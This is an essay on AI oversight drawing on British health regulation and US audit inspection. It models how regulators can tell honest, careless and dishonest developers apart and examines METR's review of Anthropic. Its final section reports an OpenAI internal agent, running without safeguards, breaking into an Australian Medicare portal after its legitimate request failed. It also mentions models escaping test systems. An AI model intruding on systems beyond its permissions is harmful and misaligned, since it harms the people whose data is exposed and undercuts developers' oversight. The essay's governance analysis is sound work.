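The government then abolished the inspectorate. It wanted private providers to compete for NHS patients, and told the new Healthcare Commission to judge hundreds of NHS hospitals and thousands of private hospitals and clinics on equal terms. Bevan and Scott explain that the commission gave up routine visits to do this. It relied instead on data that hospitals already collected and on NHS hospitals' self-assessments. In 2006–07, after severe cuts to its nursing staff, Mid Staffordshire's care went from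 poor to scandalous. The commission's annual review that year named it one of the four most improved hospital organisations in England.

Other overseers missed the danger too. Mid Staffordshire was applying to become a foundation trust, a status that gives an NHS organisation more independence. The Health Foundation, a British charity, says that the local health authority, the health department and the regulator of foundation trusts all scrutinised it, and that it won the new status shortly before the Healthcare Commission began a special investigation. In his 2013 *Press Statement* on the public inquiry's final report, the lawyer Robert Francis described "appalling and unnecessary suffering of hundreds of people" and a system that had ignored the warning signs.

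Bevan regards this as a failure of regulation, which let flagrant gaming continue for four years. Other scholars, including Michela Arnaboldi and her colleagues, argue that the targets for waiting times and finance caused the harm. They have some support from the Healthcare Commission, whose investigators reported in 2009 that managers had pursued targets to the detriment of patients. In *Damned Targets?*, Talbot (2009) gives the usual reply that every hospital in England had the same four-hour target and most met it while still looking after their patients.

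This reply shows that the target alone was not enough to cause a disaster, but the target may still be partly to blame. Pressure that most hospitals can cope with may still lead to disaster in one with weak managers and too few nurses. Francis also blamed managers for putting cost control ahead of patients, which the Health Foundation links to their pursuit of foundation status, a reward for apparent success. The two explanations fit together reasonably well, because the targets and the promised reward gave managers a reason to neglect care, and the absence of inspection visits made them less likely to be caught. Bevan used to work for the inspectorate that his explanation vindicates, but the "most improved" rating is hard to explain in any other way.

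### What an AI overseer could borrow

In AI, the nearest equivalents to waiting times and exam results are companies' tests of their models and the reports they publish. Some of a developer's duties are easy for a regulator to check, such as publishing a safety framework and releasing a model card with each model. Public rankings backed by penalties would probably improve compliance with duties like these, mostly among the lowest-ranked companies. The Future of Life Institute already ranks developers publicly, much as Hibbard recommends, but chief executives don't lose their jobs over a bad grade.

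The British evidence gives less reason to expect that withdrawing trust would improve the work of the leading companies. The best Welsh schools did no worse without league tables. Michael Barber, who ran the government's targets in England, and Le Grand both thought that shaming had improved services from "awful" to "adequate", but that further improvement would need something else.

Most safety tests are also poor targets. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between measures that work like dials, which an overseer can simply read, and "tin openers", which only show where to start asking questions. A model's score on a test of dangerous biology is a tin opener, because weak testing also produces a low score. A regulator that penalised high scores would therefore reward weak testing. A ranking based on a few published tests could also lead companies to neglect other dangers, as ambulance services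 neglected less urgent calls.

An overseer that uses such tests therefore has to check them. It could have an independent evaluator repeat a random sample, add questions the company has not seen, and talk to the engineers who ran the originals. The Healthcare Commission stopped visiting partly because it had thousands of organisations to assess, whereas an AI regulator would have only a handful.

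That small number makes other methods unworkable. England had about 600 NHS organisations, and its ambulance inspectors could spot altered records because each service answered thousands of calls. Five developers that each publish a few reports a year would not produce enough results to reveal a suspicious cluster just below a danger threshold. NHS patients also knew how long they had waited, so a survey could expose doubtful figures. A survey cannot test whether a developer's safeguards would stop an attack that has not happened, and several years without a catastrophe might be due to luck rather than good safeguards.

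The English government also had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It paid for the hospitals and could dismiss their managers, and most people agreed that waits were too long. AI executives answer to boards and investors, some of whom may accept a poor safety grade if it lets the company move quickly. It would also be harder to find out whether a stricter regime had worked. If one country adopted star ratings for AI developers, the same companies would probably keep selling the same models elsewhere, so researchers would have no separate comparison group like the one Wales provided.

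## Does outside regulation work better than self-regulation? Evidence from medicine and accounting

England's star ratings covered whole hospitals rather than individual doctors. For most of the twentieth century, British governments left doctors to judge one another, and American regulators similarly let accountants check one another. Both professions lost some of this freedom after scandals around 2000, and researchers have since studied what the new outside checks achieved.

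### The bargain behind a profession

Patients usually can't tell good treatment from bad, and neither can most officials. The state therefore strikes a bargain with the profession, whose members can. It reserves the work for licensed members, which limits competition. In return, members promise to put the public first, and their own professional body decides who may join, writes a code of conduct and expels those who break it. For British doctors this body is the General Medical Council (GMC), which Parliament created in 1858. An insider's account, *The General Medical Council* (2004), describes it as stuck between the government, a public that often sees it as a doctors' club, and a resentful profession that pays for it.

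AI researchers have no such bargain. Nobody needs a licence to train a model. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics, but membership is voluntary and expulsion would not stop anyone from working. An engineer dismissed by one company for hiding a dangerous test result can start at a rival the next week. The lack of a licence also makes it harder for conscientious engineers to refuse improper orders. A doctor can say that she would lose her licence for obeying such an order, and that any replacement would face the same problem. An engineer who refuses to skip a safety test can cite only her conscience, and her manager can ask somebody else.

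### Bristol: honest figures that nobody acted on

Doctors in Bristol failed to stop a run of avoidable deaths, even though their profession had licences, a code and the power to expel members. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Summary*, in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, the death rate for open-heart surgery on babies under one at the Bristol Royal Infirmary was about double the rate elsewhere. Between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died there than would have died at a typical English unit.

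The surgeons did not hide this. They recorded deaths, discussed them at regular meetings and sent annual returns to a national register. Some expected results to improve with practice and blamed unusually difficult cases, an explanation the inquiry's experts ruled out. The health secretary told Parliament that people had raised concerns as early as 1986, first inside the hospital and later with his department (Hansard, 2001).

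Each body that might have stepped in thought another was responsible. The government's advisory group on specialist services assumed the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring quality, while the college assumed the advisory group or the hospital was. Professor Farndon, a senior surgeon in Bristol, said in evidence quoted in the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Annex A* that the national audit "should have identified problems". But nobody was using the register to look for failing units.

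The inquiry found that the staff were dedicated and cared greatly about their patients, so it mostly proposed remedies for carelessness. It recommended published standards, regular appraisal of doctors, monitoring inside hospitals and an independent body to monitor results from outside. It also recommended abolishing clinical negligence lawsuits, because fear of them discouraged staff from admitting errors. Parliament did not abolish them, but hospitals began to publish results for children's heart surgery. Katherine Brown and colleagues later found that the UK death rate within 30 days of these operations fell from 4.3% in 2000 to 2.6% in 2010. Surgical techniques were also improving, so monitoring can't explain the whole fall.

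### Shipman: a doctor who wrote his own evidence

Reading the figures more carefully would have helped less against Harold Shipman, the family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. He usually injected them with an opioid and then certified the deaths himself. If the family wanted a cremation, a second doctor had to confirm the cause of death, but the doctors who signed for Shipman generally accepted his account. He also altered patients' notes to make them look ill, but his computer recorded the true date of each change, which helped to convict him.

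Shipman did respond to the risk of detection. Bevan and Hood note that he apparently paused the murders when he had reason to fear that someone suspected him. In March 1998 a doctor from a neighbouring practice told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated poorly and dropped the case within weeks, and he killed three more people. They caught him that summer only because he had clumsily forged a victim's will in his own favour.

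At Bristol, somebody needed to act on figures that the surgeons had honestly supplied, whereas stopping Shipman required evidence from sources other than himself. In 2007 the UK Government therefore announced changes to death certificates, coroners and the control of dangerous drugs, but conceded that no system could offer complete security against someone so devious. The main change did not take effect until September 2024. Since then, an independent senior doctor has had to review every death in England and Wales that a coroner does not investigate.

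### What the Shipman Inquiry said about the GMC

In 1976 a court convicted Shipman of forging prescriptions for pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted. The GMC sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising. Dame Janet Smith, the High Court judge who led the public inquiry into his crimes, examined how the GMC had handled complaints since then. The Independent quoted her conclusion that it had "to a very significant degree, acted in the interests of doctors".

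She proposed to take away much of the profession's control. The Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005), a response from another regulator, explains that she wanted to end the elected doctors' majority on the GMC and have a separate body judge accused doctors. In 2003 the GMC's administrative staff had closed 65% of the complaints it received. The GMC also required proof to the criminal standard in misconduct cases, which she thought too demanding where the purpose was to protect patients. The GMC has since adopted the lower civil standard. Appointed members, half of them from outside medicine, have replaced the elected majority, and a tribunal service that the GMC funds but does not direct now hears the cases.

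Smith did not claim that these reforms would have stopped Shipman. *The path to safer patients* (Gornall, 2006) quotes her rejecting the idea that satisfactory GMC procedures "could have prevented Shipman's later criminality". She criticized how the profession treated ordinary bad doctors, who are far more common.

### How many deaths before an alarm?

Statistics offered one way to catch both kinds of doctor. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a quality-control method to past records. The method could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the national register for 1991 was published. For Shipman, the alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and on which doctors he was compared with.

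The method adds up evidence as deaths occur. Suppose it compares two possibilities, that a doctor's patients die at the normal rate and that they die at twice that rate. If *E* is the number of deaths expected at the normal rate and *O* the number observed, then the evidence for the higher rate, as a ratio, is:

2^*O* × e^(−*E*)

An overseer might raise the alarm when this ratio reaches 99. A doctor whose patients died at exactly twice the normal rate would reach it after about 24 deaths, where 12 were expected. No more than about 1% of normal doctors would ever trigger the alarm by chance, but among 30,000 family doctors that could still put 300 innocent people under suspicion. Somebody would have to investigate each case, since the alarm alone would not distinguish a doctor who murders patients from one who looks after a hospice.

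### Revalidation: checking every doctor

Before these scandals, a British doctor could stay on the register until retirement without anyone checking that they were still competent. The GMC had been planning regular checks since 1988. Smith called its proposals "an expensive rubber-stamping exercise that would have misled the public", and a ministerial statement in Hansard (2005) confirmed that the launch would wait until the government had resolved her doubts. The scheme, called revalidation, began in December 2012.

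Every practising doctor now collects a file of evidence, including feedback from patients and colleagues, and discusses it each year with an appraiser, usually another doctor. A senior doctor in the organisation, the Responsible Officer, reviews the appraisals and any complaints. About every five years, this officer tells the GMC that the doctor should keep their licence, that the decision should wait, or that the doctor has not taken part.

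The GMC paid for one of two large evaluations published in 2018, UMbRELLA's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (2018), which surveyed appraisers who had seen about 30,500 doctors in a year. The appraisers had formally reported concerns about 1.7% of these doctors. They had noticed problems with another 5.2% but not reported them, and said they had resolved most of these problems during the appraisal. Many of the concerns were about health or working conditions. According to Pulse, 42% of doctors in the same survey said they had changed how they practised after their latest appraisal, though MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016) gives the response rate as only 16%.

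The government paid for the other evaluation, *Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018), which looked at whether patients did better. Hospital consultants went through revalidation at different times, so the researchers could compare trends before and after each consultant's date. They examined death and readmission rates for six conditions and procedures, including heart attacks, strokes and hip replacements, and found no effect, even among consultants whose earlier results had been poor. An effect would have been hard to show, because doctors and hospitals together explained no more than 11% of the variation in almost all of the outcomes, and the rest came from chance and differences between patients.

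Revalidation affected who stayed in practice. Among 19,334 consultants, those waiting for their first decision were 2.3 times as likely to stop practising at any given time as consultants had been before the scheme, and those whose decision had been postponed were 3.5 times as likely. Archer and colleagues did not find clear evidence that the scheme had succeeded in removing weaker doctors. Once they allowed for the number of comparisons they had made, differences in patients' death rates between leavers and stayers were not statistically significant.

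The scheme cost roughly what the government had forecast, and much of that cost was doctors' time. Appraisals generally took longer after revalidation began, although officials had expected them to take less time. Archer and colleagues could not show that the benefits justified the cost. They thought a single process for every doctor was inherently inefficient, because most reported improvements involved doctors who were already causing concern.

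Revalidation would almost certainly not have caught Shipman. He was popular with his patients, so his feedback would have been good, and he would have chosen what went into his file. One psychiatrist told UMbRELLA that he "would have ticked all the boxes". One of England's three chief inspectors of care, writing in Management in Practice, also answered "no" when asked whether revalidation would have caught him, and pointed instead to the changes in death certification. Using appraisal to look for someone like Shipman could make it less useful for other doctors. Appraisers are supposed to begin by warning doctors that they may report them to the GMC, and one admitted leaving this out because it made people less willing to talk.

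### American auditors stop marking one another's work

Accountancy abandoned self-regulation more completely than medicine did. Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. The companies choose and pay these auditors, and for about 25 years the audit firms also oversaw one another. Under this system, called peer review, another firm examined each large firm's procedures every three years, and no major firm ever failed its review.

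In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding enormous debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and Andersen's staff had shredded documents as investigators began to examine Enron. Around the same time, Deloitte completed its peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

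Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Its inspectors review the work on selected audits. If they find that an auditor did too little, the firm has to do more work on that audit and change how it does later ones.

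The inspectors also examine how each firm controls quality in general. The board keeps any criticisms of these controls secret for twelve months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. A careless firm can therefore fix the problems without embarrassment, and a firm that cares only about its reputation has a reason to do the same. In their first round, the inspectors criticised quality control at all four of the largest firms, although these firms had passed peer review for decades.

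### Did inspection make audits better?

Audit quality is hard to observe, so the strongest study measured whether investors believed companies' reported results. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) looked at how far share prices moved in the three days around a profit announcement. Shares usually rise when profits beat analysts' predictions, and they should rise further if investors trust the figures.

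Gipper and colleagues compared American companies before and after the board began inspecting their auditors. Their control group was foreign companies that also traded in the United States but whose auditors the board was not yet inspecting. After inspections began, share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to the same surprise, so a profit that would once have raised a share price by 1% now raised it by nearly 1.2%. The same law changed other rules at about the same time, which could also have affected prices. But they also found an increase among clients of small auditors, whom the board inspected in stages over three years, mostly at different times from the other changes.

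This is good evidence that public inspection was more credible than peer review. The study doesn't show how many frauds inspectors prevented or compare the benefits of inspection with the costs. Gipper and Leuz had held research and advisory posts at the board, which had no say in their conclusions.

Other studies examined the audits themselves. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that firms that inspectors criticized more went on to report more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and that those weaknesses were real. The firms also charged higher fees. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whose governments admitted the board's inspectors with those whose governments kept them out. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses, allowed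 less manipulation of profits and more often warned that a client might not survive.

That last measure may be misleading. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, had access to the board's inspection data and found that audits with such warnings tended to have more deficiencies. An auditor might add a warning to protect itself after doing poor work. Several other common measures matched the inspectors' findings.

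Inspection has not made auditing reliable. The board reported in 2025 that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in a fifth of the audits they examined the year before at the four largest firms, though they deliberately pick risky audits. Senior staff at KPMG cheated by obtaining secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from current and recent board employees, and improving the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case, which also covered cheating in training exams.

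The board has recently lost political support. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises it, but the proposal did not pass the Senate. The board's chair left that July. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members, and approved a smaller budget. The studies of the board's benefits mostly cover its first years, when Enron's collapse was still recent.

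### The conscientious, the dishonest and the careless

| Reform | Conscientious practitioner | Dishonest practitioner | Careless practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of death rates | Learns how their results compare, but may face a false alarm | Could be exposed, if the data come from someone else | Gets a warning that colleagues may have missed |
| Revalidation | Loses time, with little sign of better care | Can choose flattering evidence or move to work with weaker supervision | Sometimes gets help, but with no measured effect on patients |
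| Independent review of deaths | Has a little more paperwork | Can no longer certify a suspicious death alone | May learn of an error |
| Public inspection of auditors | Has more work, but earns more trust from investors | Has more to fear, unless they learn what inspectors will look at | Has to correct poor work |

The reforms that helped most against dishonesty took control of the evidence away from practitioners. Under revalidation, doctors still control the evidence about their own work. PCAOB inspectors still rely on the auditor's files, but they choose which ones to open, which is why KPMG's staff went to such lengths to learn in advance which ones would be inspected.

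The important change was that overseers no longer had to take a colleague's word for what had happened, or expect that colleague to review them in return. Whether they came from outside the profession mattered less than one might expect. Many PCAOB inspectors are former auditors, and the independent reviewers of deaths are doctors.

### What suits a handful of AI companies

The PCAOB's annual inspection of four large firms is a closer model for AI than a scheme that has to process every doctor in Britain. An AI inspectorate could visit each frontier developer every year, choose which safety tests to examine and read the engineers' original records. It would have to keep its choices secret. It could also give developers time to fix weak procedures privately, as the PCAOB does, but twelve months would be far too long if the weakness might let someone steal a dangerous model.

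Rival AI developers have expertise that governments lack, and they may well spot flaws that a company's own staff have missed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But as the main form of oversight, peer review would have the same weakness as in accountancy. With only five developers, a company that writes a harsh report about a rival can expect one in return before long.

A small industry also makes it difficult to use penalties that could close a firm. After Andersen's collapse, only four firms could audit the largest companies. When prosecutors found in 2005 that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, they accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of bringing charges that might have closed the firm and left only three. A government that depended on a few AI developers would probably hesitate to close one, which is another reason to have lesser penalties.

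Statistical monitoring of disasters is of little use for overseeing AI companies. Monitoring five companies would produce few false alarms, but an overseer should not wait for 24 disasters where 12 were expected before acting. It could instead count smaller events, such as models escaping from test systems, if every company had to record them in the same way. It would also need a clear duty to act on the count. Companies, independent evaluators and government institutes all test AI models now, and each could easily assume that one of the others would report a problem, the same assumption the authorities made about Bristol.

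Licensing every AI engineer would probably impose the burdens of revalidation without much benefit, because companies make the riskiest decisions. But a government could license the few people who approve a developer's safety tests and releases. Like a Responsible Officer, each would work inside the company and answer personally to a regulator. A conscientious one could refuse an unsafe launch and point out that any replacement who approved it would risk their licence too. Archer and colleagues found that the medical rules made the officer accountable but not the organisation. An AI law should avoid this flaw, because a company that wasn't accountable could give the officer too few staff to find out what was going on.

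## Can an overseer tell which kind of developer it faces?

A licensed officer inside a developer would soon learn whether its managers hide problems or miss them. An outside regulator has to infer this from the company's behaviour, and which of the four views is practical depends largely on how well the regulator can do that.

A law that requires monitors on every test system applies to well-meaning, dishonest and careless developers alike, so a regulator can apply it without knowing which kind it faces. But to decide whether to escalate, the regulator needs to know why a developer broke the law. If a developer missed its deadline for installing monitors because it lacked the engineers, a fine won't help, and if it was hoping nobody would check, more advice won't help. A regulator that can't tell these cases apart will sometimes move up the enforcement pyramid too fast and sometimes too slowly.

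### Signals a knave can afford

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer can learn something from a qualification even if the course taught nothing useful. This works if less able people find the course harder, so that only able people think the better job is worth the effort. Likewise, a signal from an AI developer is informative only if it is harder for a knave to send than for a saint.

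Suppose a regulator inspects developers it trusts less often, which saves each of them $20 million a year. A set of safety principles costs any developer $1 million to write, so they all publish one and the regulator can't use it to tell them apart. Opening internal records to outsiders costs $5 million in staff time. A saint opens its records and still gains $15 million. A knave also faces a 50% chance that the outsiders will find something that costs it $100 million. Its expected cost is $55 million, which is more than it would save, so it keeps its records closed.

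A careless developer opens its records too, because it doesn't know what is in them. An offer of access is therefore some evidence that a developer is not a knave, but the outsiders still have to look through the records to find out whether it is careless.

| Signal | Extra cost to a knave | Can a careless developer send it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles | Almost none | Yes |
| Good results on tests the company chose | Almost none, since it can leave out the bad ones | Yes, if the tests are weak |
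| Deep access for outsiders | They may find what it is hiding | Yes, and they may find its mistakes |
| Disclosure of its own failures | It gives up the benefit of hiding them | Only for failures it has noticed |
| Commitments that someone else can enforce | It can't break them when that would pay | Yes, and it may break them by accident |

In October 2026, Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This statement may well be true, but it does little to show which kind of developer Anthropic is, because a dishonest developer would have said the same, and so would a careless one that had searched badly.

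Disclosing a failure is more convincing, though less so if somebody else was about to reveal it. A knave can also admit small failures to appear candid about large ones, and it has more reason to do so once it learns that the regulator rewards reports.

An untrustworthy developer can easily make a promise that it is free to rewrite next month, as the industry's abandoned safety pledges suggest. A developer could bind itself more firmly by giving an evaluator a contractual right to publish criticism, or by depositing money that it forfeits if it breaks its promise.

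A long record of good behaviour can weaken the checks that make it useful as evidence, even though such a record looks hard to fake. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated dealings between AI users and developers, and defines trust as checking less often. In the model, safe developers pay an extra cost, while unsafe ones avoid it but face a penalty. When every developer is safe, users who check spend effort and gain nothing, so they do worse than users who never check and start to copy them. Unsafe development then becomes profitable unless the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Widespread use of safe AI emerged only where penalties were that large and checking took little enough effort that users could still do it occasionally.

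The model doesn't include a regulator that makes its own choices, but a regulator with a tight budget could drift the same way after a few years without incidents. The model also treats each developer as either always safe or always unsafe, which leaves out the ill-intentioned developer that behaves well while it waits for inspections to become less frequent.

### How much silence reveals

An overseer can put rough numbers on what a developer's behaviour implies. Suppose that 60% of developers are saints, 25% are careless and 15% are knaves. After an incident, a saint reports it with probability 0.9, a careless developer with probability 0.4 and a knave with probability 0.1. The overseer learns of an incident from a victim, and the developer has said nothing. To update its view, it multiplies each kind's share by that kind's chance of staying silent:

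- Saint: 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.060
- Careless: 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.150
- Knave: 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135

The figures add up to 0.345, and dividing each by this total gives the new chances. The table also shows the chances after a report and after silence about a second incident.

| Evidence | Saint | Careless | Knave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| The developer reported an incident | 82% | 15% | 2% |
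| Silence about one incident | 17% | 43% | 39% |
| Silence about two incidents | 3% | 41% | 56% |

A developer's failure to report one incident is strong evidence that it is not a saint, but weak evidence of whether it is careless or a knave. A knave is only 1.5 times as likely as a careless developer to stay silent, so the overseer would need to discover seven unreported incidents before it could be 90% sure that the developer was a knave rather than careless. The overseer should not wait that long when a single incident could be catastrophic.

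The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows an incident happened. Usually it hears nothing for three months, perhaps because nothing happened. If every developer has a 30% chance of an incident in that time, three months of silence changes the chances that the overseer faces each kind of developer only to about 55%, 27% and 18%. Silence is informative mainly when the overseer has another source, such as a victim, a log or an employee.

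The overseer's most useful evidence is whether the developer knew about an incident it did not report. Careless developers mostly stay silent because they have not noticed the incident, while knaves notice and keep quiet. Suppose the chance that a developer notices an incident and still says nothing is 0.05 for a saint, 0.1 for a careless developer and 0.8 for a knave. If the overseer finds an internal memo describing an unreported incident, the chance that the developer is a knave rises from 15% to 69%.

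All these probabilities are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, which would also change once developers knew how the regulator used them. A knave that expected leniency for reporting would report more often, and one that expected investigators to look for memos would write fewer of them.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and examine their practices. The auditors would have to state how far they had relied on the company's honesty. They would look at the whole organisation, including models in internal use, security and how managers make safety decisions, and could read governance records and interview staff.

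The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the third, auditors take still less for granted, and at the fourth they can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Neither of the last two levels is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research to make them so.

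An audit at the first level could confirm what a saint says about its model and catch some of a careless developer's mistakes. An audit at the second level should catch many more, because mistakes tend to leave traces in records that nobody has tried to hide. But a knave that prepared false records might pass both. An overseer that presumes the worst would therefore need a kind of audit that nobody can yet carry out, at least for claims about a model's safety.

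Stating the level would at least stop a company from presenting a light check as a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a new version of a model can make a conclusion outdated within days.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show how much an evaluator's judgement can depend on access to evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose size and wording made it weak evidence about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

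METR published a lighter check of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

By then a much deeper assessment was under way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied data on training, headcount and the use of AI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to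 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure, a combined score across many benchmarks, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain.

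Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

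METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's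 early warning threshold.

The innocent reading is fairly strong. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers, and a company worried about the pace of AI would want to keep such information private. It let METR in though no law required it to, and METR then criticised it publicly. The August wording also matched Anthropic's central estimate, and others had underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected it to be substantial.

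The less innocent reading is that Anthropic invited METR in to gain credit and then removed whatever might have embarrassed the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, which gave it a reason to sound reassuring. The unpublished sentence about exceeding a factor of two also seems unlikely to have helped a rival build anything, although it might have encouraged rivals to automate more of their own research. Carelessness is also possible, since whoever shortened the report for publication may not have noticed that the caveat mattered.

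METR saw enough to question the August report, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. This arrangement looks closer to the second of Brundage and colleagues' levels than to the first, although it covered one risk and not the whole company. A knave would probably have refused such access, so Anthropic's offer should raise an overseer's opinion of it. The redactions should lower that opinion only if they protected Anthropic's reputation and not its secrets, which a regulator with a legal right to the full text could judge by comparing the two versions. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but also thinks Congress should subpoena the company.

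### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government website is a harder case because the company did disclose it, but late and to the wrong people. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent running without the safeguards the company puts on public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a health statistics agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training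 runs".

On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. The company said that one of its models had found and used a "security vulnerability" and that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. It also offered a briefing. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days.

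The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia about the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). By his dates, 84 days passed between the breach and the email. For the first 55 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, which looks like the same kind of carelessness as its failure to monitor its test systems before the attack on Hugging Face. For the other 29 days, it knew and did not tell Australia.

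OpenAI has explained those 29 days as a misjudgement. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but now thinks it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to the parliamentary committee on 6 October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had botched the matter.

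An investigator could test this account against the following evidence.

| Evidence | Would suggest concealment | Would suggest neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages from 12 August to 10 September | Somebody wanted to tell Australia and a manager refused | Nobody had the job of telling it |
| Notices to other organisations whose systems the agents entered | OpenAI quickly told those likely to find out anyway | OpenAI was slow with all of them |
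| The choice of inbox | Staff had a better contact and avoided it | Security staff used the address they would use for any software flaw |
| What OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, knew in early September | He knew of the breach | Nobody had told him |

Whether Altman knew about the breach matters because he met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles says Altman did not mention it. If Altman knew, it would be difficult to believe that the company merely lacked the right email address. If he didn't, OpenAI had failed to tell its chief executive that one of its agents had broken into a government website, which would suggest the company was badly organised.

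OpenAI's behaviour in July also fits both explanations. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after finding the evidence, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody was looking in the Australian case. A suspicious investigator would conclude that OpenAI was prompt only when it expected to be caught. A more sympathetic one would say that the staff were dealing with a single emergency in July, but by August were sorting through an enormous number of old runs.

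The email itself is evidence against deliberate concealment, because a company determined to hide the breach would not have written to the victim unless it expected the news to leak. The government's own delays also show that an important message can sit unread or move slowly between offices without anybody wanting to hide it. On the published evidence, neglect seems more likely than concealment, but OpenAI's internal messages could easily change that conclusion.

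If Australia had required developers to notify victims within, say, three days of discovering an intrusion, OpenAI would have broken the rule whatever its motive, and investigators would have had to consider motive only when choosing the penalty. To shorten the first 55 days, Australia would also have needed a rule requiring developers to monitor their agents.
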